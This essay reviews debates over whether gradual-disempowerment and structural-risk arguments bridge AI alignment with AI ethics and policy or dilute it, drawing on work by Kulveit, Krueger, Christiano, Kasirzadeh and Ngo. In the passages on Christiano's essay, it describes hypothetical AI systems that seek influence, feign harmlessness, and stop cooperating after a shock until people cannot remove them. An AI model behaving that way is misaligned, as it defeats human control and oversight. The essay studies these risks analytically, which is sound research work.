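# Do Structural and Gradual-Disempowerment Arguments Connect AI Alignment with Ethics and Policy, or Dilute It?

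## What structural risk and gradual disempowerment mean

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that people could permanently lose influence over their future as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any coordinated power grab by AI systems. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It is one version of structural risk, the broader idea that risk can arise from incentives and competition around AI rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user. Writers usually contrast gradual disempowerment with abrupt takeover, in which AI systems seize control quickly and against human resistance. Most writers on AI catastrophe have had abrupt takeover in mind, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the slow scenarios, still treats the slow scenarios as a new class in contrast to the conventional one.

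The slow scenarios come largely from researchers in AI alignment and AI safety, but they concern wages, taxes, voting and the media, which other people have studied for much longer. Some alignment researchers welcome this overlap, while others regret it. The history of the fields involved helps explain their disagreement.

### Four fields and how they grew apart

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers, users or humanity intend. The term covers both intent alignment, where a system does what its operator means it to do, and value alignment, where a system acts in accordance with a person's values, perhaps without any instruction. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, complains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that researchers who call a model aligned are often talking only about intent. The distinction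 matters because the gradual disempowerment argument is strongest against people who think intent alignment is enough.

AI safety is the research community concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, and alignment is its technical core. AI ethics is the community concerned with fairness, accountability and the social harms of deployed systems, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and deepfakes. AI governance is work on the laws, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI. Some governance work, such as frameworks for testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, is part of AI safety, and some has no particular tie to either community.

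AI safety could be defined as any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, which would include most of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition appealing but note that it conflicts with how people in AI safety talk about their field. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says the two fields differ in emphasis, with safety researchers mostly asking what happens once AI can rival humanity for control and ethics researchers mostly asking about present-day technology.

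The difference in emphasis between AI safety and AI ethics goes back to their separate origins. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligent machines as a threat to human survival, and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that came to treat such threats as a moral priority. It traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the academic field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. When a system does harm, researchers trained in the safety tradition tend to suspect that the developers specified the wrong objective. Those trained in the ethics tradition tend to suspect that the system has absorbed an existing inequity and spread it at scale, and they will want to know whose interests the objective served. Roytburg and Miller summarize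 the difference by saying that safety treats alignment as a problem of control and ethics treats it as a problem of justice.

Separate institutions then kept the two groups apart, so a graduate student in either field could go years without needing to read anything from the other. Krueger told the news outlet Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that most academics regarded alignment as a fringe subject until quite recently. The field therefore grew up largely outside universities, in companies and non-profits, with its own training programs and its own forum, LessWrong, where researchers post findings without waiting for peer review. Much of the money came from donors close to effective altruism. The largest that Transformer describes, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024 (it also funds Transformer).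 AI ethics developed along more conventional academic lines, around principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Its two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, both date from 2018.

Two bibliographic studies suggest that most people do roughly that. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field's positions. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. That figure reflects distance more than hostility, since a narrow technical paper with no reason to mention the other field would also score low. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. They left out preprints, where much safety work appears, but adding them probably wouldn't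 close the gap.

When AI ethics and AI safety researchers do engage with each other, they often argue about attention. The distraction argument is the claim that attention to one class of AI risk takes attention and money from another. According to Häggström, ethics researchers have made this argument against AI safety far more often than safety researchers have made it against AI ethics.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

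By early 2019 analysts commonly sorted the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses a system to do harm, for example by making deepfakes to disrupt politics. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. That February, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this scheme left out a great deal. Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Remco Zwetsloot was a political science doctoral student affiliated with it. They objected that people who discuss misuse and accidents focus on the last link in a causal chain, the person who misused the system or the system that failed, when the causes often lie much further back.

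They illustrated this with a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash looked like an accident in the technical sense, and better engineers might have helped, but anyone in those jobs would have faced the same career and market pressures.

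That idea provides a test. If changing the behavior of one malicious user or careless engineer would have greatly reduced the chance of harm, then misuse or accident describes the case well enough. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the problem is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set the snow moving.

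In the Uber case, existing structures made an AI system more dangerous. AI can also change structures in dangerous ways. Suppose AI lets one nuclear power track another's missiles and submarines so well that the other can no longer count on being able to strike back. In a crisis, the exposed state has a reason to escalate first, even if its leaders want only to defend themselves and no AI system takes part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put several economic harms in the same category: monopoly, if AI favors large firms; worker displacement, if it makes capital a cheaper substitute for labor; and loss of privacy. They concluded that AI policy needed social scientists and historians as well as engineers, and that many of these problems could be addressed only through shared norms and institutions.

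So from the beginning, the idea of structural risk included concerns that an AI ethics researcher or a trade union would have listed. It is also much broader than gradual disempowerment, because it covers sudden events with structural causes, such as a nuclear exchange.

The category is still in use, but it fits awkwardly into technical work. In 2025 a large group at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues), which sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment here means that a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, where changing one person's behavior, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues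 leave structural risks out of the paper's scope because a developer can do little about them and they often call for new norms or institutions. They add that alignment techniques would still help, because a regulator can ask more of companies that know how to train a model toward a loosely specified target.

### A slow failure inside alignment

Five weeks after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, posted an essay called *What failure looks like*. Christiano thought the stock image of a malicious AI that surprises its creators was probably wrong, and described a failure in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people far better at reaching goals they can measure, but helps much less with goals they can't. It is easier to raise a citizen's reported sense of security than to prevent crime, and easier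 to raise a company's profit than to do its customers good. Societies hand more and more decisions to systems that optimize for such proxies, and over time the proxies diverge from what anyone wanted. Police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints, while companies manipulate consumers and capture regulators. People do get richer for a while, informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may be no single point at which they reach a consensus that something is. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and remarked that in the short term it would look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest. In the second part, which he called "going out with a bang", training also produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. They make themselves useful and seem harmless until a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, gives them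 the chance to stop cooperating.

The essay is a precursor to the 2025 paper, and much of its first part would fit there unchanged. But Christiano presented both parts as the main problems that would follow if researchers failed to solve intent alignment, so solving it remained the remedy. The 2025 paper does not assume that solving intent alignment would be enough.

### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

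The paper, by six authors, appeared in January 2025. ICML, a major machine learning conference, included a version that year as a position paper titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument is a chain of six claims.

The gradual-disempowerment argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures now mostly reward and produce things that people want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call these systems "fairly aligned", applying a word researchers had used for AI models to whole societies. They use the word narrowly and, in a footnote, set aside the question of whether these systems are ethical or just.

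*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that two things help keep societal systems serving human interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other, which the paper says people overlook, is that these systems need people in order to run. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative, whatever its leaders think of them. An employer who needs skilled staff has a reason to care whether schools work. Nobody has to intend these effects, and they occur to some extent under bad governments as well as good ones.

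Much of the argument depends on this claim, but direct evidence for it is hard to find because no society has ever managed without human labor. The paper acknowledges this when explaining why the dependence is so easy to miss. Its closest comparison is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing its citizens' work and so has less reason to give them a say. The comparison supports the direction of the argument but can't show how large the effect would be, because a rentier state still needs human soldiers and officials.

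The paper supposes that AI becomes more competitive than people in almost every social function, including labor, decision-making, art and companionship. Firms that replace their workers then undercut firms that keep them, so an employer who would prefer to keep people may not survive. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. A culture's ideas and customs have so far had to leave people alive and able to work, because otherwise nobody would have been left to carry them on. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical response, singles out as one of the paper's better points that this constraint disappears once AI can do the work. The deliberate controls weaken along with the automatic ones, because someone without wages can buy little, and a vote carries less weight with a government that could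 do without the voter.

AI also makes existing faults in a system worse. If the system already rewards something bad for people, AI can pursue that reward more effectively than people did. This is the same point Christiano makes about proxies.

The fifth claim is that damage in one part of society gets harder to repair through another, say by passing laws to protect jobs, as the process goes on. This is because every remedy depends on institutions that are under the same pressure. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Friendlier laws and a friendlier public then let them automate further, which brings in more profit. Meanwhile, a state with powerful AI gains new influence over what its citizens see and believe, and they find it harder to organize.

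*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment, though one might expect well-aligned AI to refuse to take part or at least warn people. For example, a retailer, a ministry and a broadcaster could each have an AI that serves it faithfully, without deceiving it or seeking power. The retailer could still dismiss its staff, the ministry could still come to depend on a handful of AI firms for its revenue, and the broadcaster could still run whatever holds an audience. In Krueger's summary in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, AI systems might end up aligned with institutions that care about profit and not, fundamentally, about people. Intent alignment could even speed up disempowerment, since a reliable system is a better substitute for an employee. It is much less clear whether value alignment would also be insufficient,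 in a world where AI systems really did look after human interests, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* maintains that the paper's scenarios do depend on misaligned AI.

The paper's last claim is that humans' loss of influence would be effectively irreversible and could plausibly end in extinction. Human societies have already produced outcomes as bad as genocide, as the paper acknowledges, but the regimes responsible still relied on people. Those people therefore kept some influence, and a system that failed to support basic human needs would eventually collapse. If AI took the place of the people, that limit would no longer hold. Humans could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and nothing in the system would restore their influence. The paper considers extinction plausible because keeping people alive and well takes a large share of the world's resources. It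 offers some proposals for slowing the process, but says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Gradual disempowerment differs from power concentration, in which a small group of people gains lasting control through AI, leaving some humans in charge. In gradual disempowerment, even owners and officials may lose control, because those who insist on keeping humans involved in decisions lose out to those who don't.

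### Shared words and unshared ones

Much of this would be familiar to a labor organizer. A strike works because an employer cannot do without the strikers, and the claim about dependence extends that reasoning from the workplace to the state and to culture. Labor politics routinely deals with job losses, lobbying, corporate influence over the media and governments that stop listening, and AI ethics has similar concerns. The paper's question about whom a perfectly obedient AI would obey comes from a different line of argument, but ethics researchers had been asking alignment researchers the same question all along.

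Other parts are foreign to both. The paper's opening premise, that present institutions are fairly aligned with human preferences, is odd for a field that starts from the inequities those institutions produce, even with the footnote about justice. The assumption that AI will outcompete people at nearly everything comes from AI safety. The conclusion uses terms from existential risk, such as permanent disempowerment, irrecoverable loss and existential catastrophe. The paper describes a loss that people could never reverse, whereas unions that lose a dispute expect to fight another. That permanence makes the loss an existential risk rather than a very bad period in economic history.

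A reader can therefore accept most steps in the argument without accepting its conclusion. That reader has good reasons to support stronger labor law, action against monopolies and public oversight of AI companies, but no particular reason to fear human extinction.

Alignment researchers have broadened their terms before, with mixed results. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to gain legitimacy by including everyday problems such as self-driving car crashes. It partly worked, but it also led to researchers who said they worked on AI safety and did not mean extinction, so the original group began to say "existential safety" to distinguish itself again.

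People who hold the bridge view think that accounts of slow, structural risk help alignment concerns reach policymakers and AI ethics researchers, who can start from the parts they recognize and follow the argument to its conclusion. People who hold the dilution view think that these accounts recast alignment concerns as familiar ones and draw effort away from alignment. The two sides disagree about whether someone who adopts the argument for its account of work and power will also accept its claim that disempowerment could be permanent.

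## The case that slow-risk arguments win alignment new allies

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace much of the disagreement between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers to how likely they think it is that somebody will be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Alignment researchers generally expect this to become possible eventually, while ethics researchers generally put the chance close to zero for the foreseeable future. Disputes about urgency, funding and proportionate regulation follow from this difference, as does some of the suspicion that the other side is arguing in bad faith.

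The bridge view is attractive because slow accounts of AI risk don't depend on this estimate. Someone who thinks rogue AI is absurd can still worry about a government that no longer needs its taxpayers. But the slow accounts also rest on a disputed premise, the forecast that AI will outdo people at almost all work. Bristow and colleagues list a milder version of it among the questions that divide people. So the bridge view works only if people find the forecast about work easier to accept than the forecast about uncontrollable agents.

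### A danger that needs no hostile machine

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued along these lines two years before he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. ("X-risk" means existential risk.) He was attacking the same division between accident and misuse that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had criticized in 2019. He wrote that calling a catastrophe an accident excuses the developers, because the word suggests that nobody could have foreseen it. Calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted to destroy the world, and almost nobody does. Krueger expects that without regulation, companies will deploy AI recklessly and leave others to bear the consequences, because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little existential risk in return for a large personal gain. He compared the problem to climate change.

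A slow-risk scenario may still end with an AI system escaping human control. Krueger points out that "structural" does not mean "not caused by out-of-control AI", and he thinks even Eliezer Yudkowsky's takeover scenarios depend on companies racing each other and cutting corners. Unlike a takeover argument, a slow-risk argument starts from the claim that companies take risks at other people's expense, which people have already seen happen.

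Krueger made his claim about persuasion in the replies under the post. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wanted to keep some word for catastrophes that an AI system's builders never wanted, because newcomers readily assume that somebody must have wanted them. He joked that people kept assuming this even after he had corrected them 25 times. They could imagine a murderous human, but thought an AI that killed everyone against its makers' wishes sounded like science fiction. Krueger replied that people who hear nothing about structure will take the concern for either a film plot about a machine that wakes up and rebels or a dull engineering fault. The structural story, he wrote, is "more plausible to more people and a sufficient cause for concern". He recommended it even to colleagues who think something closer to a pure accident is more likely.

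Byrnes's experience supports about half of this. His listeners did balk at rogue AI, but they replaced it with a villain, and incentives may be no easier to picture than rogue AI. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, observed that people who call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization did wrong. Krueger called this a good point and granted that there was a rhetorical case against his framing, but he feared that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers need only be more careful. Shah's objection matters most for policymakers, because laws have to bind particular people or organizations, and the framing that makes the danger believable could make it harder to say which of them should change.

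At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs. People on Twitter mocked him. Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy, argues in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that job loss and the threat to humanity's existence may be more closely connected than they sound, for the reasons set out in *Gradual Disempowerment*. She calls that paper's assumptions debatable but not unreasonable, or even particularly "sci fi".

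Whittlestone also suggests that the slow account can change what a person asks of policy. A universal basic income would give people without jobs money but not power. She therefore wonders whether some jobs, such as those in politics or infrastructure, should stay in human hands whatever happens to the people who hold them, which would be an odd priority for someone worried only about individual hardship. She sees a possible coalition with groups who worry that particular people, such as disabled people or those who can't use the technology, will be further marginalized. But she had worried about this kind of scenario for some time before she read the paper, so she doesn't count as a convert.

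A better example is Scientific American's 2023 essay *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, by an applied ethicist at UMass Boston. The essay dismisses takeover scenarios as science fiction because AI systems could only carry out specific tasks, a description that is now badly out of date. But it readily accepts that people who leave decisions about hiring, lending and what to watch to algorithms will gradually get worse at making such judgments themselves. It closes with T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending in a whimper, which Christiano had already used for his own slow-failure scenario. The ethicist reached the idea of gradual erosion without help from alignment researchers, but does not see it as a catastrophe, concluding that humanity will survive these losses and merely be diminished by them.

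Researchers could test Krueger's claim by giving one group of newcomers, perhaps legislative staff, an account of takeover and a comparable group a structural account. The results would support his claim if the second group more often concluded that humanity could lose control for good, still thought so some months later, and supported work to prevent it. Agreeing that AI threatens jobs wouldn't be enough, since plenty of people already think that. Krueger offered his view as a personal judgment, and nobody in the discussion under his post produced measurements for or against it.

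### How small harms are supposed to add up

A more ambitious argument is that the harms ethics researchers study could cause the catastrophe safety researchers fear. Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* to treating the two as separate subjects. One of her examples is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said that the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

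Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how connected parts affect one another, to explain how the harms would build up. They begin locally, with many different AI systems, and spread through links between sectors, as when one failed power station overloads the next. The harms then reinforce each other. For example, automation widens inequality, and disinformation makes the resulting anger harder to settle. Each round leaves society less able to correct itself. Past some threshold, a shock that society would once have absorbed brings down one system after another. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, where individually trivial contributions add up to a significant total.

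Her illustration, "the perfect storm MISTER", takes its name from the initials of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and insecure household devices give criminals a way to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Unstable markets collapse. People who no longer trust any source of information can't organize a response, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario involves no superintelligence, and most of its elements are topics an AI ethics conference could cover.

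Both accounts are slow, but Kasirzadeh describes a society that breaks down, while Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* describes one that keeps working and no longer needs people. This difference affects which present harms could contribute to catastrophe. A biased lending system plausibly adds to distrust and so to fragility, but it has no obvious part in making workers or taxpayers unnecessary. Accepting Kasirzadeh's argument therefore doesn't by itself give an ethics researcher a reason to accept the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

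The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's argument is the last one, from fragility to irreversible collapse. She considers the objection that past civilizations fell without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, and her argument needs evidence about recovery. Most economies and supply chains did recover. Her theory also calls for a modest shock to a weakened system, but the trigger in her scenario is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy system. A skeptic could reasonably say that the attack causes most of the damage and the accumulated harms make it worse.

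Kasirzadeh acknowledges much of what is missing from her argument. She does not say where the threshold lies, and she leaves to later work both the models of how the feedbacks interact and any method for calculating the probability of collapse. She maintains that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right, but neither risk has been measured, so equal plausibility would not show how likely either one is.

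Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a related criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that feedback in both Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues only makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh does include resistance, but in her description of surveillance, the government responds to it by watching citizens more closely, and democracy ends up weaker than before. Her diagram of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries, but she assumes the downward trend. Jedlička replies that people act on what they expect to happen, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail, so a society that sees trouble coming may change course well before it arrives. He doesn't show that such resistance would succeed. His point is still awkward for the bridge view, which aims to persuade people to resist, because the predicted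 collapse becomes less likely as these arguments recruit more people.

If harms are accumulating, then as AI spreads, societies should take longer to recover from shocks of similar size, and failures in one sector should cause failures in others more often. Places that have curbed manipulation or surveillance should cope better than places that haven't. Low trust or high inequality alone would not show that harms are accumulating, since both have other causes and can be reversed. If each scandal leads to repairs and new rules, the harms may be numerous without accumulating.

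Kasirzadeh's distinction has found some use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview that runs from dangerous capabilities to existential threats, divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones and puts mass unemployment and power concentration in the second group. But the term "accumulative" is not always used for existential risks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, applies it to harm that builds up through repeated everyday use. The paper treats these risks as an alternative to existential ones and calls for them to receive sustained attention too. It also argues that a specific catastrophic event is easier to imagine and communicate than a slow build-up of harm. This poses a difficulty for Krueger's argument as well, although people can find an event easy to imagine and still not believe it will happen.

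### The same companies and the same remedies

Some supporters of the bridge view make a more political argument that doesn't depend on which harm is likelier. They argue that the cause is the same in every case: a few companies make decisions that affect everyone, with very little oversight. If today's AI only imitates thought, the promise of superintelligence helps those companies excuse biased and unreliable products, and if superintelligence is close, they are risking everyone's lives. The remedies would also overlap, and include limits on computing power, competition law, liability for what models produce, lawsuits over copyright and human rights, and a slowdown in the research itself.

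On this view, AI ethics and AI safety are on the same side and should form a broad coalition, even with people whose ideas about AI they consider wrong. Ethics researchers have been better at deflating the industry's hype. Safety researchers bring urgency and are more inclined to ask whether a company should do certain research at all. Supporters also cite precedents, such as the campaigns that held back genetically modified crops in some regions and the smaller ones that stalled solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

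Bristow and colleagues lend this some support. They find that people in both fields worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, and back many of the same policy proposals. Sharing a proposal doesn't rule out conflict between the fields, though. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Roytburg and Miller treat broad support for the moratorium as evidence of common ground between the fields. But Bristow and colleagues report that the letter also drew deeply felt criticism from researchers who thought it put speculative risks ahead of harms the industry was already causing.

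The diagnosis also fits poorly with *Gradual Disempowerment*. Breaking up a few companies helps if the root problem is that they are too powerful. But if the problem is competition that punishes any firm for keeping staff it could replace, ten smaller companies might automate just as fast as two large ones. A publicly owned laboratory would have a different problem, since it could be fully accountable to voters and still train a system that pursued the wrong goals.

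Krueger himself seems wary of such a broad coalition. In the discussion under his post, he wrote that people should keep AI doing "unsavory things" separate from AI causing human extinction, and concentrate on extinction, because the lesser harms easily become too political and make coordination harder. Another problem is that people who need the support of ethics researchers may stop mentioning extinction for fear of sounding strange. Supporters of the coalition accept that this is a real drawback, but reply that the two groups would also learn from each other.

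The strongest test of the shared-battle argument would be a company or government offering a concession to only one side. It might agree to audit its models for bias but refuse any limit on training larger ones, or test them for catastrophic capabilities but do nothing about discrimination. If the two groups share a cause, both should keep pressing for the rest. If the satisfied group stopped, that would show they had shared little more than a temporary opponent.

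### Cooperation without shared reasons

Most earlier proposals for cooperation were less ambitious than this. The exception is Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, who thought "presentists" and "futurists" were having the wrong dispute. Baum proposed to redraw the sides, with people who develop AI for its intellectual interest on one and people who want it to benefit society on the other. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, mainly asked each group to take the other's work seriously. Current policies and collaborations could affect what happens much later, so researchers with long-term concerns have reason to care about them. Those with short-term concerns could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

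In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Confusing these questions leads people to argue past each other. For example, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data showing that experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Separating the questions also draws attention to a neglected subject, the long-run effects of current or slightly more advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask, for example, whether injustices that today's algorithms reinforce could make inequality irreversible. An ethics researcher could study that question, which already concerns permanent effects, without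 any interest in extinction.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, went furthest toward practical politics. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without settling why. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved in time. One of their precedents is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They suggest four areas where this could work for AI: norms about publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities shape what people see and believe. One researcher might want to regulate these tools because of commercial surveillance today, and another because they fear some future generation will use them to fix its own values in place forever, but both could support the same transparency rule.

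Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out when they stop applying, and are best treated as stopgaps. A hasty deal on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement and produces no policy.

Supporters of the shared-battle argument want the two fields to agree about where harm comes from. Stix and Maas don't need that agreement, so they don't need a slow-risk argument. An alignment researcher who fears abrupt takeover and an ethics researcher who thinks takeover is nonsense could still sign the same proposal. Kasirzadeh has moved toward this narrower kind of cooperation. In their 2026 paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on shared research problems, such as transparency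 and weak governance, but doubt that bringing the communities or their worldviews together is feasible or even desirable. They found few papers that bridged the fields even in the narrower way.

If people from both fields endorsed a specific rule for openly different reasons, and kept endorsing it as AI changed, that would be evidence for Stix and Maas's approach, and it would be fairly easy to recognize. The same agreement would be weaker evidence for the bridge view. To show that slow-risk arguments had won those allies, one would have to find people who would not have supported the rule without those arguments.

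## The case that slow-risk arguments dilute alignment

Some alignment researchers fear that new allies will bring reasons of their own that crowd out the ones AI safety started with. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, is one of these researchers. In a short forum post after Jan Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, he predicted that people would misuse the phrase as "intellectual cover" and said he meant to avoid using it. Kulveit disputed this in the replies, and other readers added dangers that Ngo hadn't mentioned.

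Ngo based the prediction on what had happened to Paul Christiano's work. He considers many of Christiano's writings valuable corrections to Eliezer Yudkowsky's outlook, which had dominated AI safety. But he thinks some of them also let people, especially at AI companies, describe their work as AI safety when they weren't trying to find methods that would still work on much more powerful systems. One of his examples is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Christiano co-wrote about practical faults, such as a cleaning robot that knocks things over.

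Ngo doesn't think the threat is imaginary. In a talk, he urged AI safety researchers to think harder about society and politics, and he has given money to ACS, Kulveit's research group. In *ricraz's Shortform*, he lists that gift among about $460,000 in donations and includes the group among the people with whom he has his most productive research discussions. He objects to what a popular phrase can do to a research field once people who don't share the original concern start using it.

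### Belonging to AI safety without facing takeover

Ngo expects people who are uncomfortable with the idea of AI takeover to misuse the concept of gradual disempowerment. It gives them an existential risk they can name without mentioning takeover, so they can count themselves as part of the AI safety coalition when it suits them. Work on systems capable of seizing power would then suffer. If a company can fill its safety team with people who never expect to encounter such a system, they have little reason to ask whether their methods would work on one.

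Kulveit granted some risk of this but said it mostly didn't match his experience. Ngo replied that he wouldn't expect it to match yet, because the people engaged with the idea so far were mostly sincere, and many already worried about takeover. This is reasonable, since a phrase has to spread before many people can misuse it. But it makes the prediction hard to check, because Ngo didn't say when the misuse should become visible.

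*Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written by one of the paper's authors about a year after it, reports that the term has spread both inside and outside AI safety, and that people often contrast it with misalignment or rogue AI. Someone who wanted to worry about only one of these risks could use that contrast. But the author rejects it, and thinks one of the most likely outcomes is that competition pushes people to hand over power and race recklessly at the same time, until a rogue system appears. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly treats the slow process in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* as what happens if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. Both pieces still treat takeover and extinction as risks.

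Kulveit's stronger reply was that the idea makes a poor excuse. A researcher who trains a company's chatbot to follow instructions would like to hear that safety requires this work, but if the gradual disempowerment argument is right, obedient systems may hasten people's loss of influence. Ngo answered that the idea only has to be more convenient than the idea of AI takeover, and that the question is how much people want a replacement for it. Kulveit seems to have in mind someone who accepts the whole argument and ends up with an uncomfortable view of their employer, while Ngo seems to have in mind someone who takes only the phrase and uses it to name a respectable risk that unfolds slowly and has no obvious culprit.

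Kulveit also observed that people who would rather not think about gradual disempowerment have little else in common. Some share Yudkowsky's outlook and complain that the topic distracts everyone from the likelihood of dying very soon. Others are optimistic about current alignment methods and the AI companies, and feel that it distracts from helping the good company win. A third group wants alignment to be a neat technical puzzle that doesn't require thinking about who holds power. Kulveit elsewhere compares this evasion to a shell game.

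The optimists are the most relevant group for Ngo's prediction because one would expect them to use the idea as cover. Kulveit reports that they avoid it, which counts against Ngo. But Kulveit named nobody, and anyone who had adopted the phrase as cover would not be among its opponents.

### What Vox made of Christiano's essay

Ngo illustrated the danger with a 2019 Vox article in which Dylan Matthews retold Christiano's *What failure looks like* under the headline "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Ngo suspects that both Christiano and Matthews wanted to distance themselves from Yudkowsky's scenarios. He says Christiano's wording played down things like robot armies, and that Vox then misread Christiano and played them down further.

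Matthews described the first half of Christiano's essay fairly well. He wrote that it envisions human irrelevance and not exactly human extinction, and in that half people do lose the ability to steer society but nobody gets killed. Christiano discussed the article in the comments under his essay and thought this part was more accurate than the rest.

Matthews's retelling changes the second half much more. In the essay, influence-seeking systems stop cooperating after a shock, and by then they are too sophisticated for people to get rid of. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect. Matthews also describes a massive breakdown, but in his account the machines that remain are persuasive and keep giving advice that some of us will take.

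Matthews took "influence" to mean social influence, the kind a startup founder needs over investors. Christiano meant something closer to natural selection, in which systems that tend to increase their own power and numbers will become common unless somebody removes them. Matthews worried that an influence-seeking system would get worse at its assigned task, whereas Christiano worried that it would come into conflict with people and be far more capable than they are.

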